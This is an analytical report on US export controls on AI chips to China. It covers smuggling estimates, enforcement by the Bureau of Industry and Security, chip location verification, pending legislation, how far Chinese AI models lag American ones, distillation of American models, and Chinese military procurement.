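| | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | | | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

The researchers disagree less about how many chips were smuggled than about which models they were. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 83% were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed 67% and counted more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed about half were Blackwells, because the Financial Times found that the B200 was widely available in China and the most sought-after chip on the market there. Epoch AI's case for newer chips is fairly strong, but the agreement on numbers is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk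 built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI modelled its count of dealers on the same study.

Trade statistics can be used to check for smuggling without relying on prosecutors or journalists. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a mismatch, because smugglers have to hide the destination from Malaysian authorities but have much less to fear from Chinese customs.

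If the whole $3.2 billion difference were smuggled AI servers, with the same prices and mix of chips as Super Micro's, it would equal about 180,000 H100e. Smuggling through Malaysia alone would then equal more than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate, making a total of under 200,000 hard to believe. But some of the difference could be innocent, since China would record ordinary servers made in Malaysia and resold through Singapore as imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia would not record them as exports to China. Adding the difference to the other estimates could also double-count servers from the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases.

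### What would narrow the range

Liaw's trial could settle how much of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China, if prosecutors present shipping records or serial numbers. A full inventory of Megaspeed's equipment would do the same for the 50,000 missing GPUs. These are the two largest cases, so better figures for them would remove much of the uncertainty about the chips investigators already know about.

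A random check would do more than another prosecution to show how often smugglers get caught. If Nvidia and its server makers gave BIS a list of everything they had sold to buyers in Southeast Asia, inspectors could pick 400 servers from it at random. If 40 were missing, about 10% of all the servers on the list would be missing, give or take three percentage points. Researchers could then estimate the total number smuggled from sales, without having to guess that rate.

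Dummy servers could fool a quick visual check, so inspectors would need to see the machines running and match their serial numbers. CNAS proposes software that would let owners prove their chips are not in China, and a requirement to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes hands abroad. Either measure would produce the same kind of data as inspections, but for many more chips. Checks on foreign buyers would still miss chips that smugglers bought through US companies, as in Operation Gatekeeper.

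## What enforcement can achieve

Better enforcement could probably cut chip smuggling a lot without ending it. It could be even more effective against chip rentals, because a large data centre is hard to hide and its owner has to keep buying from American suppliers. BIS is a small agency, though, and officials in other departments say the Commerce Department was unwilling to use the powers it already had.

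### BIS's budget, staff and powers

Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for 2026, less than the $313 million the White House had requested for 2026. The money pays for writing rules and reviewing licences as well as catching smugglers. CNAS put the enforcement budget at $55 million in 2025, and estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from just three deals reported in the press. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2025 would have cost nearly $9 billion, and BIS's whole budget for 2026 was less than 3% of that.

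Enforcement is less hopeless than this comparison makes it look. Nearly all the smuggled chips come from one company and pass through a few server makers, so a single investigation can expose a very large scheme.

In 2025 BIS had fewer than 200 special agents to police all controlled exports, and about a dozen export control officers abroad. One officer, based in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers carry out end-use checks by visiting a buyer, finding the goods and comparing them with the export papers. BIS has recently done roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year. Checks in China need the Chinese government's consent. Since October 2022, BIS has been able to put a buyer on a list that makes shipments harder if a government blocks a check for 60 days, and to add the buyer to the Entity List after another 60 days.

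Someone who wilfully breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years and pay up to $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil fines of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. It can also cut a company off from American exports, which nearly put ZTE out of business in 2018 and which a server maker would probably fear more than a fine.

Sellers do much of the checking themselves. BIS's May 2025 guidance tells them to find out when a customer was founded, who owns it, and whether its data centre has the power and cooling to run the chips it orders. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the November 2026 rule also requires data centres and foundries to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

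### The quarrel over Megaspeed

BIS could also have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, using almost no resources. A committee of several departments, led by Commerce, decides such listings. On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*).

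According to unnamed sources cited in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), White House and intelligence officials began pressing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed in the autumn of 2025, and he received an intelligence memo on the matter in May 2026. The sources say that at a White House meeting on 5 November, Bessent asked him why the company still wasn't on the list, and Lutnick said he would look into it. They say he had resisted because he feared escalating the trade war with China. Commerce says the conversation with Bessent never took place.

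These sources may not be neutral, since Bessent and Lutnick have been rivals since both wanted to run the Treasury. But the public record supports the critics on one important point. As of 11 November, Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List in more than a year. Former Commerce officials make similar complaints in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. Bessent also said President Trump had made it clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100, but Trump had approved sales of the more capable H200.

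A scandal at Nvidia made the quarrel public. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, after news of his affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The next day, *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out.

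The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the remote-access rule on 16 November and said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). BIS still has to administer the rule, however. If the Commerce Department remains reluctant, it could undo much of the rule by approving most licence applications.

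### When smuggling pays

A smuggler has to weigh the mark-up in China against the risk of losing the goods. Suppose he buys servers for $10 million and can sell them in China for $15 million, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's range for resale prices. If the servers get through, he makes $5 million. If officials seize them and he pays the maximum civil fine of twice their value, he loses $30 million. He breaks even when

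seizure risk = mark-up ÷ (1 + mark-up + fine)

where the mark-up and the fine are multiples of what he paid. In this example the answer is 0.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 14%. If the risk is higher than that, smuggling loses money on average.

| Mark-up in China | Break-even seizure risk, no fine | Break-even seizure risk, fine of twice the value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 200% | 67% | 40% |

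So officials don't need to stop most shipments if they can collect the fines, but often they can't. One of the three men charged in the Super Micro case in March 2026 is a fugitive, and so is the man prosecutors added in December. Dealers in China break no Chinese law by selling the chips. The column without a fine is more realistic for people whom American courts can't reach. Epoch AI guesses that investigators and journalists find a quarter of the smuggling. That estimate can't be compared directly with these figures, because they often find the smuggling after the chips have arrived. The calculation leaves out prison, which probably matters more than fines to someone living in California.

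Stricter enforcement partly undermines itself. If it makes chips scarcer in China, the mark-up rises and smugglers will accept more risk. But the higher price still hurts buyers, because a company that pays twice the normal price gets half as many chips for its money.

The mark-up also measures scarcity. If chips reached Shenzhen as easily as Singapore, competing dealers would push the price down to about the same level in both cities. In September 2024 the Financial Times found that small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 at small American ones. That suggests these older chips weren't scarce in China at the time. The price of an H200 server on the mainland tripled in the year to October 2026, but the worldwide shortage and Beijing's own import limits probably explain part of the rise.

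### Certified dealers, tracked shipments and rewards

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a CSIS study by Harithas, identifies 11 smuggling tactics, from the first purchase to shipment through a third country. He proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shippers, with digital shipping papers. If a shipment didn't arrive on time, the shipper would have to tell BIS, which could then send an inspector.

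This would hinder small resellers and catch goods that disappear on the way. The costs would fall on distributors and shippers, and honest buyers would have fewer suppliers. But a front company can accept the servers at the declared address and send them to China later. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices can follow goods past the first address, but smugglers can look for the trackers and repack the servers.

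Rewards for informants would be cheap. CNAS proposes copying the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. The SEC's programme has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies at least $7 billion in penalties. On the same terms, an employee whose evidence led to a $200 million fine would receive $20–60 million. CNAS also proposes letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

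I expect rewards to work best against large schemes, because a company can't order thousands of servers under false pretences without several employees noticing.

Whistleblower rewards would be less effective where the violator has no money in the United States, since there would be no penalty to share with the informant. BIS would also need staff to sort good tips from bad ones.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

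Location verification would let BIS or a company check where a chip is after the sale. The most promising version uses the time a signal takes to travel:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and measures how long the reply took.
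4. The landmark repeats the test and uses the fastest reply, since network traffic can only add delay.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres between chip and landmark. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 20 milliseconds over fibre, or 13 over a radio link at the full speed of light.

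The time a chip takes to reply to a server at a known location, called a landmark, limits how far away the chip can be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers this method harder to fake than GPS, because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. The method is much less precise than GPS, because cables don't run straight and equipment adds delay. That hardly matters in Malaysia, which is far from China, but Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark would have to be very close to a chip there. Several landmarks narrow the area further because the chip must be within range of all of them, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

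*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that researchers have built a basic location check for the H100 and that manufacturers could add it to existing chips through a firmware update. But a smuggler can keep a chip offline. A missing reply doesn't show where the chip is, so someone has to visit its last known address. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could also have a machine in Singapore reply while the chip was in China.

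CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that signal checks backed by inspections would produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that one organisation track where each chip should be, even after several resales, and that an independent company run the landmarks. In a separate comparison, CSET found signal checks more cost-effective than physical inspections.

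Location checks don't stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one.

### Nvidia's objections

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches and backdoors into chips, saying they would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government.

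The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports location checks, replies that the Clipper Chip let officials read private messages, while a location check reveals only roughly where a chip is. Under the Chip Security Act, the main bill on the subject, companies would hold the data and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The reply answers the comparison with Clipper fairly well, because a chip can report its location without giving anyone the ability to switch the chip off. But the software could still have flaws that hackers could exploit, and foreign customers may not believe that it does only what Nvidia says it does.

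The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

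Nvidia itself has since weakened the claim of infeasibility. On 30 November it began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to run software that estimates their chips' location from signal delay and other data. The system covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. That is less than 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026.

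### Making sellers liable for their customers

Congress could also make sellers liable when their customers divert chips, even if the sellers didn't know. A seller that believes a customer's lies may now escape liability, so it has little reason to investigate a profitable customer closely. Nvidia and the server makers know far more about their customers than BIS does, and they can afford to send inspectors.

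Liability would cost Nvidia relatively little while chips are scarce, because it could turn down a doubtful buyer and sell the same chips to someone else. Smaller distributors have fewer alternatives, and a large fine could bankrupt them. Honest start-ups in places like Malaysia would be hurt most, because sellers would avoid any customer without a long record. A milder rule would make exporters report credible evidence of diversion, which the Chip Security Act would do, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

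### The bills in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The bill as drafted would accept inspections, signal checks or a company's own statement as evidence of where its chips are. Company statements would add little, since smugglers already sign false ones.

In July lawmakers moved to add the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking tools and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over chip exports. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

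Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text of the defense bill released on 8 December, after the elections, includes chip tracking, congressional power over advanced chip exports and a version of the MATCH Act. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

In January 2026 the House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22. It would give BIS clear legal power to control the rental of chips over the internet, which BIS has long said its rules do not cover. The defence bill also addresses remote access. Chris McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would make Commerce require licences for such access. Commerce could then no longer drop the November policy by withdrawing its own rule.

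Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Both parties want tighter controls, according to AFP's *US Congress eyes tightened chip controls after Nvidia scandal* (2026), so delay is probably a bigger danger to these bills than the change of Congress. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that the president might have to bargain over them.

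### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore says it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to suppliers. In February 2025 police and customs officers searched 22 places and arrested nine people. Three face fraud charges for allegedly misleading server makers about who would use the equipment. Singaporean police have also been investigating Megaspeed.

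Fraud law cannot fully replace export controls, because a seller who knows the real destination is not a victim of fraud. Singapore's customs officers also never see most of the goods that Nvidia bills to customers there. In Nvidia's 2025 fiscal year, those customers accounted for 18% of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%.

Malaysia's formal rules go further. Since July 2025 companies have needed a permit to export American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country, and must give the authorities 30 days' notice. The permit requirement doesn't restrict Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysian data centres, and Malaysia has a strong interest in keeping that business. But the November rule gives the Malaysian government a reason to be stricter, since Malaysian companies now need American licences for their own chips and could face further restrictions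 if smuggling continues.

### How to tell whether enforcement works

The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of enforcement because it can rise when officials catch a larger share of smugglers or when there are more smugglers to catch. Prices are more useful. If enforcement is working, the price of a Blackwell server in Shenzhen should rise relative to the price in Singapore, and Chinese dealers should have fewer to sell. Both changes matter because a higher price alone could just mean that Chinese companies want more chips.

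If enforcement is working, the gap between Chinese and Malaysian figures for the server trade should shrink, without similar gaps opening elsewhere. Random inspections of Southeast Asian data centres should also find fewer missing servers each year.

The controls can work even if some smuggling continues. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e were smuggled into China in 2025, equal to almost a quarter of all the compute in the country at the end of that year. If enforcement cut the flow to 100,000 a year, smuggling would add only about 3% annually to the nearly 3 million H100e that China may have at the end of 2026. China's supply of compute would then depend far more on Huawei's production and foreign rentals.

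## Whether fewer chips mean weaker AI and a weaker military

In 2026 the best Chinese AI models were roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on who measured. That lag is short for companies with perhaps a tenth of their rivals' compute, but it doesn't by itself disprove the claim that fewer chips mean weaker AI. Chinese developers trained most of their leading models on American chips, and some allegedly copied from American models too. The link between chips and military strength is harder to establish, because an army needs few chips to run a model that anyone can download.

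### Three months or eight?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models by their scores on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each leading open model, he found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the best open model on 3 December, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

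This measure depends heavily on the date used. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had announced the model on 24 October and already offered it through its own service. The gap on the announcement date was 53 days.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a much larger gap that spring. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched American models about two months old on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI (2026) found that on its own selection of tests the model matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not have trained on. On one of these, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming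 language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public mathematics test, they scored 97% and 100%.

To combine such results, CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities that best fit the test results, on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time. An eight-month lag can make a big difference when models are improving this fast.

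Cybersecurity tests also tend to show larger gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag for GLM-5.3, a Zhipu model, at six to seven months in October. Epoch AI's broader index showed an average lag of four months for open models since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. At that lag, the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can.

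In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In December, it found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, at attacking three simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

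| Measured by | Date | Model | What they tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Combined index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best open models | Combined index | 4 months on average |
| AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Attacks on simulated networks | 4–5 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including unpublished tests | 8 months |

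The figures differ partly because they cover different models and months. Developers can also tune a model to score well on well-known public tests, which is harder to do with CAISI's unpublished ones. Cyber tests may instead understate what a developer can build, since Moonshot says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) before releasing the weights. Most of these figures are for open models, so they overstate China's lag if a Chinese company has a better closed one.

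None of the tests covers models that American companies have not released. If an American company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, a Chinese model that seems three months behind is actually six months behind what the company's researchers are using. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but American companies have an extra reason to, because rivals can copy from a model once it is on sale.

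### How far behind should a tenfold shortage put China?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A rough calculation shows how far behind such a shortage would put a company, if the leader's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, like the world total:

1. If only compute mattered, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be where the leader was 29 months earlier, because 2.6 multiplied by itself over 2.4 years is about 10.
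2. But methods also improve, and they spread. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold every year, and the follower learns them immediately. The lag falls to about 13 months.
3. Suppose that copying from the leader's models saves another threefold. The lag falls to about seven months.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The calculation matches that average exactly only by luck, since both threefold savings are assumptions. But it shows that compute can matter a great deal even if the follower is only a few months behind.

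It also suggests that, on the same assumptions, halving Chinese companies' compute would add about four months to their lag. Cutting it by a third, roughly what the November rule could do if BIS refused every licence, would add a little over two months.

### Better methods

Chinese developers have found ways to save compute. DeepSeek devised a way to compress the data a model stores about text it has already read, and a way to train a model by comparing several of its own answers to the same question. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI's o1, which R1 rivalled on some tests, took ten times as many.

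OpenAI had already shown that such a model was possible, though, and knowing that something works spares developers many failed experiments. American companies can also read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods with more chips. This is why Epoch AI doubts that better methods favour the companies with less compute. Testing a new method takes compute too, and companies with plenty of it have produced many of the most important innovations.

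CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Low prices are weaker evidence of efficiency than they seem, because Chinese companies accept thin profits to win customers and electricity costs less in China than in many parts of the United States (Fortune, 2026).

### Copying from American models

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The developer can use the stronger model to write practice problems, show its reasoning, clean up a dataset or grade the weaker model's answers. Companies often do this with their own models, but American companies object when competitors use theirs this way without permission.

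In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or fragments of text. DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens for the part of R1's training in which the model imitates good answers. CNAS says each company's share of the Claude data would be larger than that "by orders of magnitude", but by its own numbers an equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times as much.

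How much distillation helps is hard to measure. When DeepSeek trained smaller Alibaba models on R1's answers, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a difficult mathematics test, close to R1's 80%. The smallest version scored 29%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. A proper test would require training the same large model twice, once with the copied data and once without. CNAS says that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data.

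Researchers have also looked for signs of copying in test results. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's poor cyber results in July support the allegations of copying by Chinese developers. American companies try to stop their models from writing exploits, so there would have been less to copy. But Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, may have put its effort into other skills. CNAS offers the same explanation for Chinese models' relative strength in science and coding.

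Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand (The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*). CyberScoop reported that he did not explain how the government knew about the distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce said there was no evidence and that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

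The ministry's point about timing is somewhat persuasive. According to Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That is too short for a complete training run, which might take three months, but long enough to collect Fable 5's answers for the final stage of training.

Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls look less effective than they are, because people mistake copied progress for home-grown innovation (Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the same announcement to argue for chip controls, as a Fudan University memo (2026) noted. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar distillation campaigns. If Anthropic is right, the controls may keep Chinese companies from overtaking American ones, but won't keep them far behind while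 the copying continues.

### Foreign chips and smaller returns

A simpler explanation for the small gap is that Chinese companies have been training on good chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, reports that the companies still train their best models largely on Blackwell-class chips, which they reach through partners abroad. This contradicts ChinaTalk's view that network delays would probably keep them from training large models on rented chips. If Asia Society is right, the small gap is weak evidence of what would happen if the controls kept American chips from Chinese developers.

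The remaining possibility is that extra compute helps less than American companies assume. Epoch AI found that the best models are not always the ones with the most training compute. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, but its open model Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models when it came out in December, almost three times as far behind as K3.1 Pro was at its release.

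K3.1 Pro is also evidence that compute matters. Moonshot built it on the same base as Kimi K3 and says the main change was much more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error. It also says that adding compute produced steady gains. Moonshot has an interest in advertising its methods, but it is unlikely to have used scarce compute this way if the gains were small.

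These explanations could all be true, but they have different consequences for policy. If rented chips explain most of the small gap, the November rule should widen it. If distillation explains most of it, blocking fraudulent accounts could matter as much as blocking chips. If Chinese methods are better, or extra compute does little, denying China chips will achieve less than supporters hope.

### Where the shortage shows

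Chinese developers say they are short of compute. Lin Junyang of Alibaba told the January 2026 conference at Tsinghua that OpenAI devotes a massive amount of compute to research on its next models, while at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources" (Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026)). The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* puts American computing infrastructure at 10 to 100 times the size of China's and says the shortage forces Chinese companies to concentrate on current projects.

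Customers notice the shortage too. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because demand had nearly filled its computing cluster, according to TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch* (2026). Such a surge could overwhelm a company anywhere, but Fortune (2024) had reported two years earlier that Chinese companies were rationing their AI services. Kuaishou limited the number of people who could try its video model, and Moonshot warned users that it might run short of computing power at busy times.

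Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Low prices explain some of this difference, but a company without enough chips to serve more customers also can't earn much more, which leaves it less money for its next model.

A chip shortage probably hurts experiments more than finished models. AI companies spend most of their research compute on experiments rather than final training runs. A company short of chips can protect its flagship model by cancelling experiments, and its benchmark scores won't be affected until the next model or the one after that. The current gap in scores may therefore understate the effect of the shortage.

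### What the Chinese military buys

The best public evidence on military use comes from the purchasing records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, examined 343 contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Its purchases included AI for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, logistics and information warfare.

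A second CSET study, *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), identified 97 AI chips in 24 public PLA contracts from 2020. American companies had designed nearly all of them. This shows that the PLA preferred American chips, but not how many it had. The PLA keeps its most sensitive purchases secret, and the sample predates both the chip controls and the current generation of AI models.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) compiles a larger, more recent set of 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were leading suppliers, but many of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts reported no state ownership. This supports Gregory Allen's argument that a ban on sales to the military alone would be easy to evade.

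The PLA also uses commercial models. CNAS reports that Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, has worked with a Chinese company on a system that runs on DeepSeek's AI.

### How many chips does an army need?

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. Three ordinary servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte H100s, could hold the whole model with some memory left over for running it. The 1,776 H100s that reached China in the Texas smuggling case would be enough for 74 copies. No realistic level of enforcement could keep the PLA from getting that many chips, and it can download the model for free. Missiles and small drones mostly need much weaker chips, which the AI chip thresholds don't cover.

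Supporters of denial can answer that a few copies of a model cannot do everything an army wants. Analysing a constant stream of satellite images and intercepted messages takes a lot of compute, as does simulating thousands of possible battles. The quality of the PLA's models also depends on how much compute Chinese companies have for training, even if the PLA needs little of its own.

A cyberattacker can make up for a weaker AI model with more attempts, but those take more chips. British and American testers gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and it completed one (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The two best American models completed six and seven. At those rates, an attacker using K3 would need six or seven times as many attempts for each success. Ten attempts are too few for a precise ratio, and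 the network had no active defenders, but a shortage of chips would clearly hurt an attacker with a weaker model more.

A lag of a few months matters much less for most weapons, because armed forces take years to buy equipment and learn to use it. The PLA could gain more from training its officers to use an eight-month-old model well than from getting the latest one. Cyber operations are an exception, since an attacker whose model finds a security flaw first can exploit it before defenders fix it.

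Denying China advanced chips can therefore limit how widely the PLA uses AI, and perhaps how good its models are, but it cannot stop the PLA from using AI. Whether that benefit outweighs the drawbacks depends on which military uses matter most, and public purchasing records don't show how much computing each use takes.

### What would show that the limits are biting

The November rule will test how much Chinese AI depends on compute. Data-centre operators with large Chinese customers need licences by 17 February 2027, and a big model takes months to train, so any effect on new Chinese models should appear in the second half of that year. If Chinese companies lose access to most of the chips they rent and still stay four to eight months behind through 2028, compute matters less than supporters of denial think.

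The rough calculation above predicts an extra lag of only about two months, which is less than the difference between today's estimates. Researchers could detect it only by using the same unpublished tests each time. The effect could be considerably larger if Chinese companies do most of their best training on the rented chips, as Asia Society's account suggests. But the gap could also widen because American companies get better at blocking distillation in the same period, and Beijing could hide the rule's effect by letting in the H200s from Hong Kong.

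Other signs should appear sooner. Chinese companies might raise prices, restrict subscriptions for longer, or stop increasing the size of their training runs. The PLA might start asking in its contract notices for smaller models, or for computing centres that several units share.

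## Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, and what they cost American firms

The controls have probably helped Chinese toolmakers and led to better software for Huawei's chips, but they have slowed China's production of advanced chips. Many American suppliers lost money when Washington put their Chinese customers on its export blacklist. Nvidia has lost most of its legal sales to China, but its sales elsewhere have grown so fast that the loss has not visibly limited its research.

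These results are too weak to support the case for selling advanced chips to China. Supporters of sales argue that a ban builds up Huawei and its suppliers, and that the lost revenue weakens the American companies the controls are meant to keep ahead.

### Growth that might have happened anyway

China's chip industry has grown quickly since 2022, but that doesn't show the controls caused it. The government set up the Big Fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 called for 70% domestic content in core components within ten years. Factories take years to build, so some of the recent growth may come from those earlier investments. The AI boom has also raised demand for chips everywhere.

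State money alone had been slow to build up Chinese chipmaking. The market research firm IC Insights found that factories in China, many of them foreign-owned, made 12.7% of the chips the country used in 2011 and 16.7% in 2021. Chinese manufacturers had little reason to try local suppliers while they could buy better products abroad.

Nobody can observe how the industry would have grown without the controls. Economists therefore compare companies that a control affected with similar ones that it didn't:

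effect = change among affected firms − change among unaffected firms

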